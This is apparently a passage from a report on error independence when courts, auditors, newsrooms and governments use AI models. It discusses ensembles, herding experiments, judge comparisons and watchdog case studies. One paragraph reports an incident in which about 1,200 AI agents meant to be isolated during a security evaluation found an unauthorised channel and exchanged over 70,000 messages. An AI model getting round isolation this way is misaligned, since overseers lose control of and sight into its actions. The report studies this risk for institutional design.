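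Another experiment used a more elaborate procedure. Some models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and another model audited each quotation without being told what it was supposed to show. Ordinary code then computed a verdict or abstained. When the larger Qwen proposed quotations, using Gemma instead of Qwen as the auditor did not make the verdicts more independent of the larger Qwen's own judgement. The overlap was 0.54 with Gemma and 0.43 with Qwen, and the margins of error were wide enough for the true values to be equal. In general, the outcome depended mostly on the auditing model and little on the proposing models. If the designers of a check can choose only one model carefully, it should probably be the auditor.

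Replacing a judge's verdict with the procedure's, whenever the procedure reached one, helped most where the two overlapped least. The larger Qwen (κ = 0.34) gained 10 percentage points, while the small Qwen (κ = 0.65) gained 3. This is consistent with theory, but the evidence comes from six arrangements and two judges, and the larger Qwen was the weaker judge, so it had more room to improve. Its gain brought it to 186 correct claims, the same number the small Qwen had reached alone at a fraction of the cost.

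The published counts can also be used to test a simpler procedure, in which two models answer separately and people examine every disagreement. The larger Qwen gets about 140 claims wrong. Pairing it with Gemma, from another company, exposes about 25 of these mistakes (fewer than one in five) and gives people about 40 disagreements to examine. Pairing it with the small Qwen, from the same developer, exposes about 72 (roughly half) and gives them about 92 disagreements.

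Even the better pair leaves many errors undetected. The two sizes of Qwen agree on about 200 claims, and about 65 of those answers are wrong, so an office that treated agreement as confirmation would accept about 65 wrong answers.

### Weights that take overlap into account

A vote counts every model equally, but a group can do better by giving more weight to members that add new information. Suppose models A, B and C estimate the same figure with errors of equal size. A's and B's errors correlate at 0.8, and C's errors correlate at 0.2 with each of theirs. The best weights are then about 27 percent each for A and B and 47 percent for C. Even if C's average squared error were 50 percent larger than the others', its best weight would still be slightly higher than either of theirs.

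Douven asked 15 models for the probability of events on Manifold Markets, a prediction site where people trade with play money. He used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to learn weights for the models' forecasts from 160 older questions, then tested the weights on 94 questions that closed after all the models' training had ended. The weighted forecasts beat every individual model and the usual averages. A neural network, which can find more complicated patterns, did about equally well. When Douven searched for formulas that approximated the network, the simplest useful one used only how the models disagreed. He concludes that the benefit comes from combining models that differ, though a model can also receive weight just for being accurate.

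Testing models on old cases can make them look better than they are. In the study, large commercial models seemed to be 35.8 percent better than small ones that run on an office's own computers, but the gap shrank to 8.9 percent on questions that closed after every model's training ended. The training data for some of the larger models probably included the outcomes of the older questions. An office could be misled in the same way if it tested a model on a fraud described in a published audit or court ruling that was in the model's training data. The people trading on the site were also substantially more accurate than the models, even when Douven used only the prices from before each model's training ended.

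### Building an ensemble for a check

These experiments suggest a procedure for an office that wants to use several models. Most of the steps have some evidence to support them, but nobody has tested the whole procedure in a court, audit office or newsroom.

The office should choose models for the ensemble by measuring how much their errors overlap. It needs cases with known answers that no model has seen, and the simplest source is unpublished files in which staff have planted errors. A version of Ghanem's ratio of joint failures is useful to an auditor whose model reviews documents that another model wrote. The auditor divides the rate at which its model misses the other model's own mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes from an unrelated source. If it misses 30 percent of the former and 10 percent of the latter, the ratio is 3, and the two models share blind spots.

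A few hundred planted errors are enough to estimate roughly how often two models miss the same ones. If each model misses 10 percent of 300 errors, both should miss about 3 of the same errors when their misses are independent, and about 11 when the correlation is 0.3. Independent models would both miss 7 or more only about one time in thirty. The same test couldn't reliably distinguish a correlation of 0.2 from one of 0.3, so an office shouldn't choose between models based on small differences. It should also exclude models that are too inaccurate to be useful, since models that often guess can appear independent.

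Each member should then commit to an answer before seeing any other member's. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) recommends this for AI systems that review scientific work, along with recording where each model came from. The paper doesn't test the recommendation, but experiments support its reasoning. Pavlíček and colleagues review studies in which models abandoned correct answers to join a wrong consensus. In another study, a model shifted its judgement towards a score it was shown, even when instructed to ignore it. Most of the benefit that researchers had credited to debate between models came from the vote on their first answers.

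Instructing the members to work separately may not be enough to keep them apart. Törnberg opens with an incident from July 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation during a security evaluation, but found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. An office could prevent most of this by running each model on a separate system and storing its answer where the others cannot read it.

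The members should also have different evidence where the office can get it, since changing the models cannot correct errors in a record they all share. For a government contract, one model might read the procurement database, another the record of payments, and a third the contractor's own accounts. Each will sometimes lack the information it needs, and it must be able to report that instead of guessing. Models do not always do this. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the real evidence and left only passages about other claims, the small Qwen still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims. In one case the elaborate procedure rejected the claim that a vegan diet saves 365 animals a year because an unrelated passage mentioned a prank website called React 365.

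When the members' answers differ, the case should go to a person, along with the dissenting answer, instead of being settled by a vote. How practical this is depends on how often the members disagree. In the software experiment they disagreed on at most about one input in a thousand, but the two sizes of Qwen disagreed on nearly a third of the claims. An office that can't examine that many could start with the cases where the most money is at stake. It should also examine a random sample of the cases on which all members agree, because this is the only way to find the mistakes they share.

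None of this keeps an office independent of other offices. Two offices that test the same ten models and pick the three with the least overlap will tend to pick the same three. To stay independent of each other, they would have to compare their choices, test the finished ensembles against the same planted errors, and accept that one of them may have to use a slightly worse combination. No office gains by using the worse combination, so an outsider, such as a legislature or a common standards body, would probably have to ask them to coordinate.

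## Experiments that compare AI with human professionals

People often make the same mistakes because the same pressure acts on all of them. They follow colleagues who have already decided, or feel sorry for the same defendant. If AI resists such pressures, using it could remove some shared causes of error. Researchers have tested whether language models resist them by repeating experiments first run on traders and judges.

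### Following the crowd

An information cascade occurs when people set aside their own information and follow what others have done. This can happen even when everyone reasons well. Suppose several offices examine the same contract in turn. Each has its own evidence, which is right 70 percent of the time, and sees the earlier offices' verdicts. The first two report that the contract is clean. The third has evidence of misuse, but two verdicts outweigh one piece of evidence, so it reports that the contract is clean too. The fourth office learns nothing new from that verdict, so it and every later office also report that the contract is clean, whatever their own evidence shows.

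If each office's own evidence points to the right verdict 70 percent of the time, and offices start copying the leading verdict once it is ahead by two, the chance that they copy the wrong one is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16 percent, however many offices join. If 21 offices each reported their own evidence instead, the majority would be wrong less than 3 percent of the time.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tests whether language models behave this way by repeating an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino (2009) ran with 32 finance professionals in London. The participants traded an imaginary asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time, and could see the price and the earlier trades. They had to say what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, so anyone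 who gave the same answer to both was ignoring the signal. Hansen and Lee gave the same task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

The experiment has two main versions. In the first, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so traders should always follow their own signal. In the second, the market maker who sets the price thinks that the traders probably know nothing, so the price moves too little and copying earlier traders can be profitable. For example, after two purchases the price is only 58, but a trader who works out what those purchases imply should value the asset at about 69 even after a bad signal, and so should buy.

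| Traders' choices (percent of decisions) | People, first version | Models, first version | People, second version | Models, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal, good or bad | 46 | 61 | 51 | 97 |
| Followed one signal, didn't trade on the other | 20 | 29 | 20 | 3 |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Didn't trade whatever the signal | 12 | 0.1 | 17 | 0 |
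| Traded against both signals | 3 | 0 | under 1 | 0 |

Hansen and Lee put the rate of human cascades at around 20 percent, but that figure excludes people who refused to trade whatever their signal. With those people included, humans disregarded their signal in 31 percent of decisions in the first version and about 29 percent in the second. The models did so in just under 10 percent of decisions in the first version and in none in the second.

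The models behind these averages differed widely. In the first version, Llama 3 followed both signals in 98 percent of decisions, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37 and 38 percent, less often than people. The latter two models usually followed one signal and declined to trade on the other, which is a milder fault than ignoring both.

The results changed little when the models were told to act like a person driven partly by greed and fear, or when the play money was made worthless. People also follow the crowd to protect their reputations. A trading game hardly tests this pressure, which is probably stronger in an audit office. The staff who decide whether to publish a model's findings have careers to protect, even though the model has none.

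### The same mistake without copying

The models avoided following the crowd mainly by ignoring it. In nearly two-thirds of the reasons they gave, they valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. In one round, the price had fallen from 50 to 15.52, and two of the AI traders chose to buy even after a bad signal, because 30 is more than 15.52. But that price means that the earlier trades implied a 15.52 percent chance of the asset being worth 100. A bad signal lowers the chance to

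$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1552}{0.3 \times 0.1552 + 0.7 \times 0.8448} \approx 7.3\%$$

so they should have sold.

This mistake makes traders err together even when they aren't imitating each other. Anyone who values the asset at either 30 or 70 will buy whenever the price is below 30, whatever their signal. All of the models' cascade trades in the first version went against the crowd, as we would expect if they were making this mistake. In another round, every trader played by Claude 3.5 declined to trade at a price of 30 after a bad signal, when all of them should have sold. They made the same error because they reasoned in the same way, not because they copied each other.

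Ignoring other people's information can also lead to worse decisions. In the second version, copying was the best choice in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never did it. The models' average expected winnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money when Hansen and Lee told them which situations made copying optimal. An auditor's AI would waste evidence in a similar way if it disregarded a newspaper's well-documented report. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable, because an office that reports its own evidence helps everyone who decides later, even if the office would be right more often by following others.

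Another weakness was that some models' decisions changed with the colours of the signals. The original experiment used white for good news and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, and explained this in the instructions, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards. Llama 3 began making the same trade whatever the signal, while Nova Pro stayed mostly rational and Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. With the new colours, four offices that all used Claude 3.5 would have agreed on the wrong answer every time, whereas if each had used a different one of these models, their answers would have conflicted and somebody could have investigated.

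Hansen and Lee deliberately set aside the risk of many firms relying on similar models, and they ran the experiment separately for each model. Their results are decent evidence that models copy less than people in this setting, but they don't measure how independent two offices with AI would be. Studies reviewed by Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that models may also be more easily swayed when they read each other's arguments. The AI traders saw only a list of trades and a signal whose reliability they knew exactly, so they could easily calculate from the signal and neglect everything else.

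### Sympathy and precedent

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges were influenced by sympathy for the defendant but not by precedent. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, as were law students who had taken part in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing the model to decide more like a judge, but none worked.

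A misleading portrayal of the defendant could sway the sympathy of every judge who reads the file and push them all toward the same error, whichever party appointed them. A model that disregards the portrayal avoids that mistake. But a misguided precedent could lead every model that reliably follows precedent into the same error, so replacing the judges with GPT-4o would swap one shared source of error for another.

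The evidence about the judges is also thin, because only 31 judges were spread over four versions, or about eight per version. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, which covers an April 2026 lecture by Posner, the defendant's attributes influenced the judges only marginally. In Posner and Saran's second comparison, sympathy had no detectable effect on either the judges or the model.

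### A question with an answer key

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a more routine problem that 61 federal judges had already tackled. A car accident had happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and a court had to decide which of the two states' laws applied. A court in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to apply a more flexible standard, which the researchers took to require the law of the state where both parties lived. The problem had eight versions, which varied the state where the accident happened, the state where the court sat, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic.

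GPT-5 gave the answer that the researchers counted as correct in 100 percent of cases, while the judges did so in 52 percent, according to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech report on the study. Two courts that both used GPT-5 would have shared no errors on this problem because neither would have made any, so the public would have benefited from better accuracy rather than more independence.

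The judges' mistakes were probably not independent either. A French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, reports that the judges were all correct in two of the eight versions, both set in Wyoming. If each version had the same number of judges, they were correct about 36 percent of the time in the other six. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, that difference in difficulty alone implies a correlation of at least 0.3 between the errors of two randomly chosen judges. With fewer than eight judges per version, luck could account for some of the difference.

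The same account describes a flaw in the design. Wyoming's rule always pointed to the place of the accident, and South Dakota's standard always pointed to the parties' home state, so a judge who simply preferred one of those answers would seem to obey the law in one state and break it in the other. Some of the 48 percent may also reflect legitimate discretion, since a flexible standard lets judges weigh other considerations. The original experiment might also have been in GPT-5's training text, which would make a perfect score less impressive.

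Computertrends reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, OpenAI's o4-mini 79 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75, while Llama 4 Scout and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each scored 50.

These scores don't show how much the models' errors overlapped. A model that always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, so it would score exactly 50 percent. If Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both did this, their error correlation was 1, but if one of them always chose the law of the parties' home state instead, it was −1. Measuring the overlap would require each model's answers to each version.

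The comparison is also lopsided because the 61 judges each have their own training and habits, whereas GPT-5's answers all come from one system that the researchers questioned repeatedly. Asking it more often shows how consistent it is, but doesn't add independent judges.

### Whether judges ought to vary

Posner doubts that perfect obedience to rules makes a good judge. He and Saran argue that the judges' willingness to depart from rules, which looks like a weakness, is a strength because it lets them avoid bad results. Law students followed the law as strictly as GPT-4o did, and Posner asked in his lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He suggests that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which don't always give the real reasons for a decision.

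Suppose that following a rule produces an injustice in 5 percent of cases, and that either of two bodies, such as a court and an ombudsman, can correct it. If both bodies use models that always follow the rule, they correct none of these injustices. If each body instead relies on a person who independently notices and corrects half of them, the injustice remains in only 1.25 percent of cases.

However, variation is useful only if people depart from the rule mainly when it does harm. In the choice-of-law experiment, the judges departed from the expected answer almost half the time, and not noticeably more often when it favoured the less sympathetic party. Some also made plain factual or legal errors. Their departures look more like random variation than mercy, although a technical question about car accidents gives a judge little reason to be merciful. The objection is stronger where the rules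 are harsh or out of date, because there a person who can overrule the model protects the public better than a second model that follows the same rule.

### Whether models can interpret the law at all

Much legal work has no agreed correct answer to check against. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue that models aren't yet fit for this sort of work. First, in the published examples they examined, small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question could change the answer, sometimes enough to alter the outcome of a case. Second, even a perfectly repeatable answer may measure the wrong thing, because a model predicts text, and they see no good argument yet that its predictions match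 what a community of speakers means by a word.

These problems would affect error independence in opposite ways. If answers depend on wording, two offices that phrase a question differently will often get different answers from the same model. Their errors would be less correlated, but only because the answers would be more random, and each office could rephrase the question until it got the answer it wanted. If models instead misinterpret legal terms in the same way, making them more reliable would only make them repeat the same mistake more consistently.

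GPT-5's perfect score partly addresses the complaint about reliability, because the model stayed correct when the researchers changed the court, the accident and the parties. But the test was a narrow problem with a stated doctrine, which is much easier to get right consistently than the meaning of "landscaping".

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more optimistic, with experimental evidence that AI can help legal decision-makers reach the right results in contract disputes. It proposes that the parties to a contract name in advance the AI system whose interpretation will carry weight. That should stop either side from searching for a favourable model after a dispute begins. But if most contracts named the same popular system, its misreadings would recur across those contracts.

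### When models disagree

Even if AI copies less than people do and is less moved by sympathy, two offices gain error independence only if their models make different mistakes. Models from different developers do give different answers to some questions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five systems made 158,388 decisions about whether to advise breaking a contract. In each case, the person breaking the contract had a more profitable opportunity and could fully compensate the other party. When the person asking was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time.

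If these questions had right answers, the two models could both be wrong in at most 3.9 percent of cases, because one of them must be right whenever they disagree. But they would send the other 96 percent or so, where they disagree, to a person, which would save hardly any work. Their disagreement is also about values, and two models that differ over whether it is acceptable to break a promise can still overlook the same inflated invoice.

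Copies of one model can disagree too. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw money from a fund before its investments paid off. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, so staying becomes less attractive as more investors leave. For example, if a fund has ten equal investors and must sell $1.25 of assets for every $1 it pays out, four withdrawals reduce what the other six eventually receive by a sixth. Everyone should withdraw if the investments are very weak and stay if they are very strong. In between, the best choice depends on what the others do.

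In that middle range, language models with identical instructions formed different beliefs about the other investors, and only some of them withdrew. But when each model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the investments' soundness, the models formed the same belief and behaved much as theory predicts. They had differed earlier because they were guessing at each other's behaviour, and the differences disappeared once they had evidence. Courts and auditors mostly have to establish what happened, so running several copies of one model is unlikely to give them much useful disagreement.

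Anand and colleagues also tested simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error. When the fund's investments could default, these algorithms learned from their losses to withdraw too often. They stayed invested too rarely to discover that doing so could be profitable. They all made the same mistake because they had learned from similar losses.

### Party labels

Human judges' votes differ somewhat according to the party of the president who appointed them. A model might also judge identical conduct differently depending on which party it helps. Researchers could check for this with Posner and Saran's method for testing sympathy, by changing only the official's party in the file and seeing whether the verdict changes. Posner and Saran's experiments varied sympathy and the law but not party, so a model that passed them could still be partisan. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 struggled when the colours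 were reversed so that "green" meant bad news, even though the instructions said so plainly. That is a reason for caution, because party names probably carry stronger associations than colours.

It also matters whether models from different developers lean the same way. Two models that favour the same party would be more likely to both miss its misuse than two that favour opposite parties, as with offices under party control. Feng, Park and colleagues showed with partisan versions of one small model that training can produce opposite blind spots. General-purpose models learn from much the same public text, so a common leaning seems more likely among them, but only testing several developers' models on the same files would establish whether they share one. Such a leaning would be harder to correct than partisanship among human staff. An election can put a rival party in charge of a legislature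 or an inspectorate, but a bias shared by every office's model would remain until the developers retrained the models or the offices replaced them.

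## Case reports: small watchdogs with cheap AI analysis

AI changes how an existing check works when a court or an audit office adopts it, but it adds a new check when it lets a local newsroom analyze state accounts that the newsroom never had the staff to read.

How much a new watchdog adds depends mostly on which cases it examines. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse in a year, and the existing checks examine 100 of them and catch 80. A new watchdog examines 50 cases and catches half. If all 50 come from the 900 that nobody has examined, it catches 25 that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. If they are a typical 50 of the 100 already examined, the existing checks missed only 10 of them, so the new watchdog adds about 5, and probably fewer because those cases are hard to spot.

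Brian Chau, who founded the investigative outlet Effort News, argues in The Dossier's *Using AI To Break Stories, And The Doomsday Cult Haunting Big Tech* that stories sit untouched for years in grant tables and legal filings because nobody wants to read millions of pages. His staff use AI to read the documents and look for patterns, and they write the articles themselves.

### New readings of shared records

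The Delaware comparison used two public documents, a press release and the 79-page report behind it. Besides the caveat about the $117 million, Delaware LIVE lists costs in the report that the governor's announcement left out. Replacing the state's old payroll and finance systems may cost more than $150 million, and spending on weight-loss drugs for state employees could rise from $84.1 million to $127.5 million in a year. These are useful leads, but every other check on power had access to the same report.

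The caveat wasn't new either. The state's efficiency programme, GEAR (2023), had described an earlier estimate of $76 million to $80 million as a "rough order of magnitude", drawn from about 70 percent of its projects. Delaware Public Media (2025) quoted the programme's director using the same phrase about $110 million. The estimate keeps growing, but nobody can learn how much Delaware has saved by rereading the annual report. Dietrich and List found the same limit for jurors who all hear the same testimony. Somebody would have to compare the estimates with budgets and payments, project by project.

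A new reading can still be valuable when the evidence is sufficient but the people responsible have misread it. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a member of the public in Estonia who used AI to build a program that looks for mistakes in legislation. The program flagged a flaw in draft legislation that anyone in parliament could have read. The flaw let online casinos avoid tax and cost the state about €2 million a month.

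Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged the Estonian parliament to consider using AI too. That would probably reduce mistakes in the law. But if parliament's staff and outside volunteers ran the same model, the staff would correct the mistakes it could detect, leaving the volunteers to look for the ones it misses.

### Records that nobody had put together

Effort's investigation of Partners for a New Economy came closer to producing new evidence. The fund belongs to the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which keeps 106 funds in one account, so the foundation's donor list doesn't show which fund each donor supported. According to Blaze Media's *This startup is automating investigative journalism. Is that a good thing?*, Effort had AI look up all 249 of the foundation's donors in 2024 and search each one's financial records for a gift to the fund. Chau estimates the work would take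 people at least a month, which is plausible because a month allows about 40 minutes per donor. He also says the time from first lead to finished article has fallen from 4–10 days to 1–4.

Chau's claim that the foundation "hides" these donations seems too strong, since Partners for a New Economy names funding partners on its own website. Ford Foundation's *Swiss Philanthropy Foundation* lists a $500,000 grant for the fund, approved in September 2023, and Hewlett Foundation's *Swiss Philanthropy Foundation* also describes its support. The search could add a single table built from scattered records and any donors that the fund doesn't name.

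The figures are Chau's own, given to a sympathetic outlet, and they don't include an error rate. An error rate of only 2 percent would mean that about five of the 249 donors were wrongly matched. Effort could check 50 randomly chosen donors by hand, and if it found no mistakes, it could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about 6 percent. At 40 minutes each, the checks would take about four days, as long as Effort now spends on a whole article. Careful checking could therefore use up much of the time AI saves.

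The most ambitious project is a partnership between Open the Books, a group that tracks government spending, and Citizen Portal. They plan to link spending records to an AI index of over a million hours of officials' recorded remarks and meetings, according to Open the Books' *BIG NEWS*. One person working full time would need about 500 years to listen to all the recordings, so a good deal of this must be evidence that no other check has examined. The recordings also come from a different source than the spending records, so an error in the spending database wouldn't affect them.

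However, the announcement describes a tool but reports no findings. Open the Books hopes that pattern recognition will reveal fraud early, but when fraud is rare, it is hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, and a tool catches 90 percent of the fraud while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest payments. Among a million payments, it would flag 900 fraudulent and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8 percent of the flagged payments would be fraudulent. A small watchdog could not investigate nearly 11,000 payments, and publishing them without investigation would mean accusing thousands of innocent people.

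### One set of accounts, several reports

Effort launched with a story saying that the US Conference of Catholic Bishops got 81 percent of its revenue from federal contracts to help refugees and migrants. Chau discussed the figure with Collins and Collins in *US Financial Data + $$$ + AI = Insane Scandals*. The bishops' 2024 accounts contain two revenue totals. The government money, about $180 million, is 81.8 percent of the smaller total (about $220 million) but about 60 percent of the larger (just over $300 million).

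The difference is an item of about $80 million called "net assets released from restrictions". This is normally money that donors gave for a particular purpose and an organisation has since become free to spend. There are good reasons to leave it out, since it isn't new income. But Chau said he had been rushing to launch and had "never really fully looked into" it. AI had made the records quick to search, but someone still needed time to decide which total to use.

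Chau's more substantial finding is that organisations could win a small award and then apply to extend it, sometimes to a hundred times the original amount, although the programme limited initial awards to $4.5 million a year. In the interview he guessed that the programme as a whole had also grown about a hundredfold, from $60 million to $1.2 billion, but that is a twentyfold increase.

The story then spread to Europe. The Spanish-language InfoVaticana's *141 millones al año* (2026) and the Polish Do Rzeczy's *Miliony dolarów dla amerykańskiego episkopatu. Środki pójdą na pomoc migrantom* both credited Effort and repeated its percentage. InfoVaticana's headline also misreported a $141 million grant as $141 million a year. Its article gives that sum as the total award, which began in September 2021 and of which the government had paid out just over $80 million. Because both reports relied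 on Effort's analysis, the appearance of the 81 percent figure in three outlets amounts to little more than one check.

The bishops' dependence on federal money was already known. In January, Townhall's *After Losing Government Immigration Money, Catholic Bishops Question America’s ‘Moral Role’* (2026) said that government contracts had supplied half of their revenue in 2023. The 2024 share was also out of date by the time Effort's story came out. The government had suspended the funding, and the refugee programme's revenue had fallen sharply, according to EWTN News' *U.S. bishops post $43.6M gain despite refugee-program revenue plunge* (2026).

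An outlet's politics can add variety by leading it to records that others neglect, but they can also make it less careful with a finding it likes. Townhall described the contracts as money for resettling "illegal immigrants", although refugees enter the country legally. One of the podcast's hosts called the arrangements "basically scams", but Chau's figures show that the organisations depended on federal contracts, which isn't evidence of fraud. A watchdog with opposite politics would have had a reason to question both descriptions.

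### Searching the Epstein files

Sometimes the records are public but there are too many to read. CBS News' *Massive trove of Epstein files released by DOJ* describes the January 2026 release of 3 million documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Sourcebase News, a new outlet, uses AI to search collections of this size. Its co-founder Glenn Kessler, formerly the Washington Post's fact-checker, says that the reporter Marilyn Thompson used the tool to uncover a little-noticed FBI investigation into threats against Epstein's victims. Finding these documents gave other checks on power evidence they had probably not used.

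Sourcebase's AI cites sources for its assertions so that reporters can check the originals. This is a good safeguard against invented findings, but it doesn't help reporters find documents that the search missed. Kessler also points out that a genuine document can mislead. A sworn deposition, for example, can contain a lie. He gives no error rate for the tool.

No search can find what the government has not released. A journalist discussing NPR's reporting in an appearance on PBS described tracing one allegation in the files to an interview, then finding nothing more about the allegation in the released documents. People discovered this gap by following up a clue that the interview existed, which is a different task from summarising the documents at hand.

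A release can also expose people who deserve protection. Daily Maverick (2026) reports that some of Epstein's victims received threats and that strangers photographed their homes. The Justice Department says it corrected redaction errors quickly when people reported them. An AI tool can find a victim's name in seconds, just as it can find a buried investigation, so the newsroom has to decide what to withhold.

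Other outlets search the same files with AI, including The Epstein Files, which produced *The DOJ Said It Was Done. It Wasn't*. The files were famous, so this overlap doesn't show that a shared model directed the outlets to them. Still, watchdogs that use one model to find the most promising leads may all receive the same list. If five watchdogs each investigate the top 50 of 1,000 leads on a shared ranking, they cover only 50 leads between them, compared with about 226 if each chose 50 at random. They could keep some of the ranking's benefit by taking the most promising leads and dividing the rest among themselves.

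### What governments gain

Governments can use the same technology to read what the public sends them. In 2025 the British government's tool, Consult, sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. This took about two hours and cost £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Stokel-Walker reports that experts then spent 22 hours on checks. That comes to half a penny and about 1.6 seconds of expert time per response, so the experts can't have read more than a small share of them.

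The government says that Consult is at least as accurate as people. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83 percent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 percent of the time. The comparison favors Consult because it had two chances to match.

A fairer figure is how often Consult matched one group, averaged over the two. If agreement means giving a response the same single theme, and $x$ is the share of responses on which all three agreed, that average is $(0.83 + x)/2$. The share $x$ is at most 0.55 because the two groups agreed on 55 percent of responses. Consult matched exactly one group on a further $0.83 - x$ of responses. This can happen only where the groups disagreed, so $0.83 - x$ is at most 0.45 and $x$ is at least 0.38. Consult therefore matched a group between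 about 60 and 69 percent of the time, which is better than 55 percent but by much less than the published figures suggest.

Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) reported that an earlier trial on a Scottish consultation produced "nearly identical results", but experts had reviewed the output first. The government hopes to save 75,000 days of work a year by using Consult widely. With such wide use, any kind of argument that the tool tends to misfile could be missed in many consultations.

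AI also makes it easier to write to the government. Chris Schmitz, a researcher who spoke to Stokel-Walker, says that people in Britain can already use an AI tool to object to planning applications, and he worries that machine-written responses will discredit public participation. Small groups could then lose influence even though each can write more, because officials would trust the responses as a whole less. The Independent Water Commission's *Summary of Responses to the Call for Evidence* has separate entries for two campaign groups, Surfers Against Sewage and WildFish. Treating campaigns separately may help officials consider their arguments without counting thousands of similar letters as separate evidence.

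Redaction is a more direct threat to watchdogs. In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and officials black out whatever the law lets them withhold. Customs and Border Protection planned to have Google's AI recommend what to black out, and employees would review its suggestions, according to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, citing the Washington Post. The agency's parent department expected to use AI on about 100,000 to 140,000 requests, more than a tenth of the total. The Interior Department uses Microsoft tools to find material that may be protected by lawyer-client confidentiality, and the Justice Department has a tool for video.

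Faster processing would help watchdogs too, since a record is more useful while the decision it concerns is still open. But if an official accepts the AI's mistaken suggestion to hide a payment, every newsroom that receives the record will miss that payment, whichever model it uses. The official also has more reason to fear releasing too much than too little, because a person whose name slips through will complain, while a reporter who can't see a hidden sentence may not know there is a reason to. Agencies could reveal part of the problem by publishing how often reviewers reject the AI's suggestions and how often appeals get the text restored.

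### Who gains more

If AI lets everyone read ten times as much, a ministry with a hundred analysts keeps its lead over a newsroom with one. But the newsroom may gain more in practice if it previously had no time to read official reports. It also needs only one discrepancy to start an inquiry, whereas a ministry that is hiding something has to keep it out of every record a watchdog might compare.

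Small watchdogs lose that advantage when they can't get the records. The government decides which records to release, and it can produce more text for others to read. Stokel-Walker reports that US officials plan to use Google's Gemini to speed up deregulation, partly by drafting the supporting text for new rules. The Italian Senate has used AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters, which saves staff time but weakens an opposition tactic. Help from suppliers may also favour larger bodies, since OpenAI designed its oversight programme for government institutions. Small watchdogs probably gain most from records that the law already requires the government to disclose, while governments gain more when officials control what is released.

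These cases don't show how often the new watchdogs succeed, because founders publicise launches and successes more readily than failures. One failure that did get coverage is Objection AI, which Aron D'Souza launched with backing from the investor Peter Thiel to judge claims in the media. Its website later went offline (Parmar, 2026, *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*). With less famous backers, its closure might have gone unreported. A volunteer group that ran a county budget through a chatbot and got nonsense would be even less likely to make the news.

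Somebody with power also has to act on a finding. The prime minister responded to the Estonian discovery, perhaps because the mistake was costing the state money. Officials will be slower to act on a finding that embarrasses them. A small watchdog can't subpoena records, freeze a payment or overturn a decision, so it has to persuade a court, an auditor or a legislature to take up the case. If one party controls all of those bodies, they may not act even when the watchdog is right.

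## Surveys and purchasing records: which models the checks use

A small watchdog has to persuade courts, auditors and legislatures, which have started using AI themselves. They can choose from many models, but this variety can make their mistakes more independent of one another only if they choose different ones.

### Federal judges

The best evidence about courts comes from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). In December 2025, they emailed a short survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, with each type represented in proportion to its numbers. Only 112 replied, or 22 percent.

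Of the judges who replied, 62 percent had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22 percent used one weekly or daily. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, which doesn't account for judges choosing whether to reply. If none of the judges who didn't reply had used AI, the share of the whole sample who had used it would be 14 percent. Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey is very weak evidence about appeals courts.

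| Tool | Judges who had used it for work (percent) | Judges who used it weekly or daily (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Westlaw's AI research tools (Thomson Reuters) | 38.4 | 13.4 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 28.6 | 4.5 |
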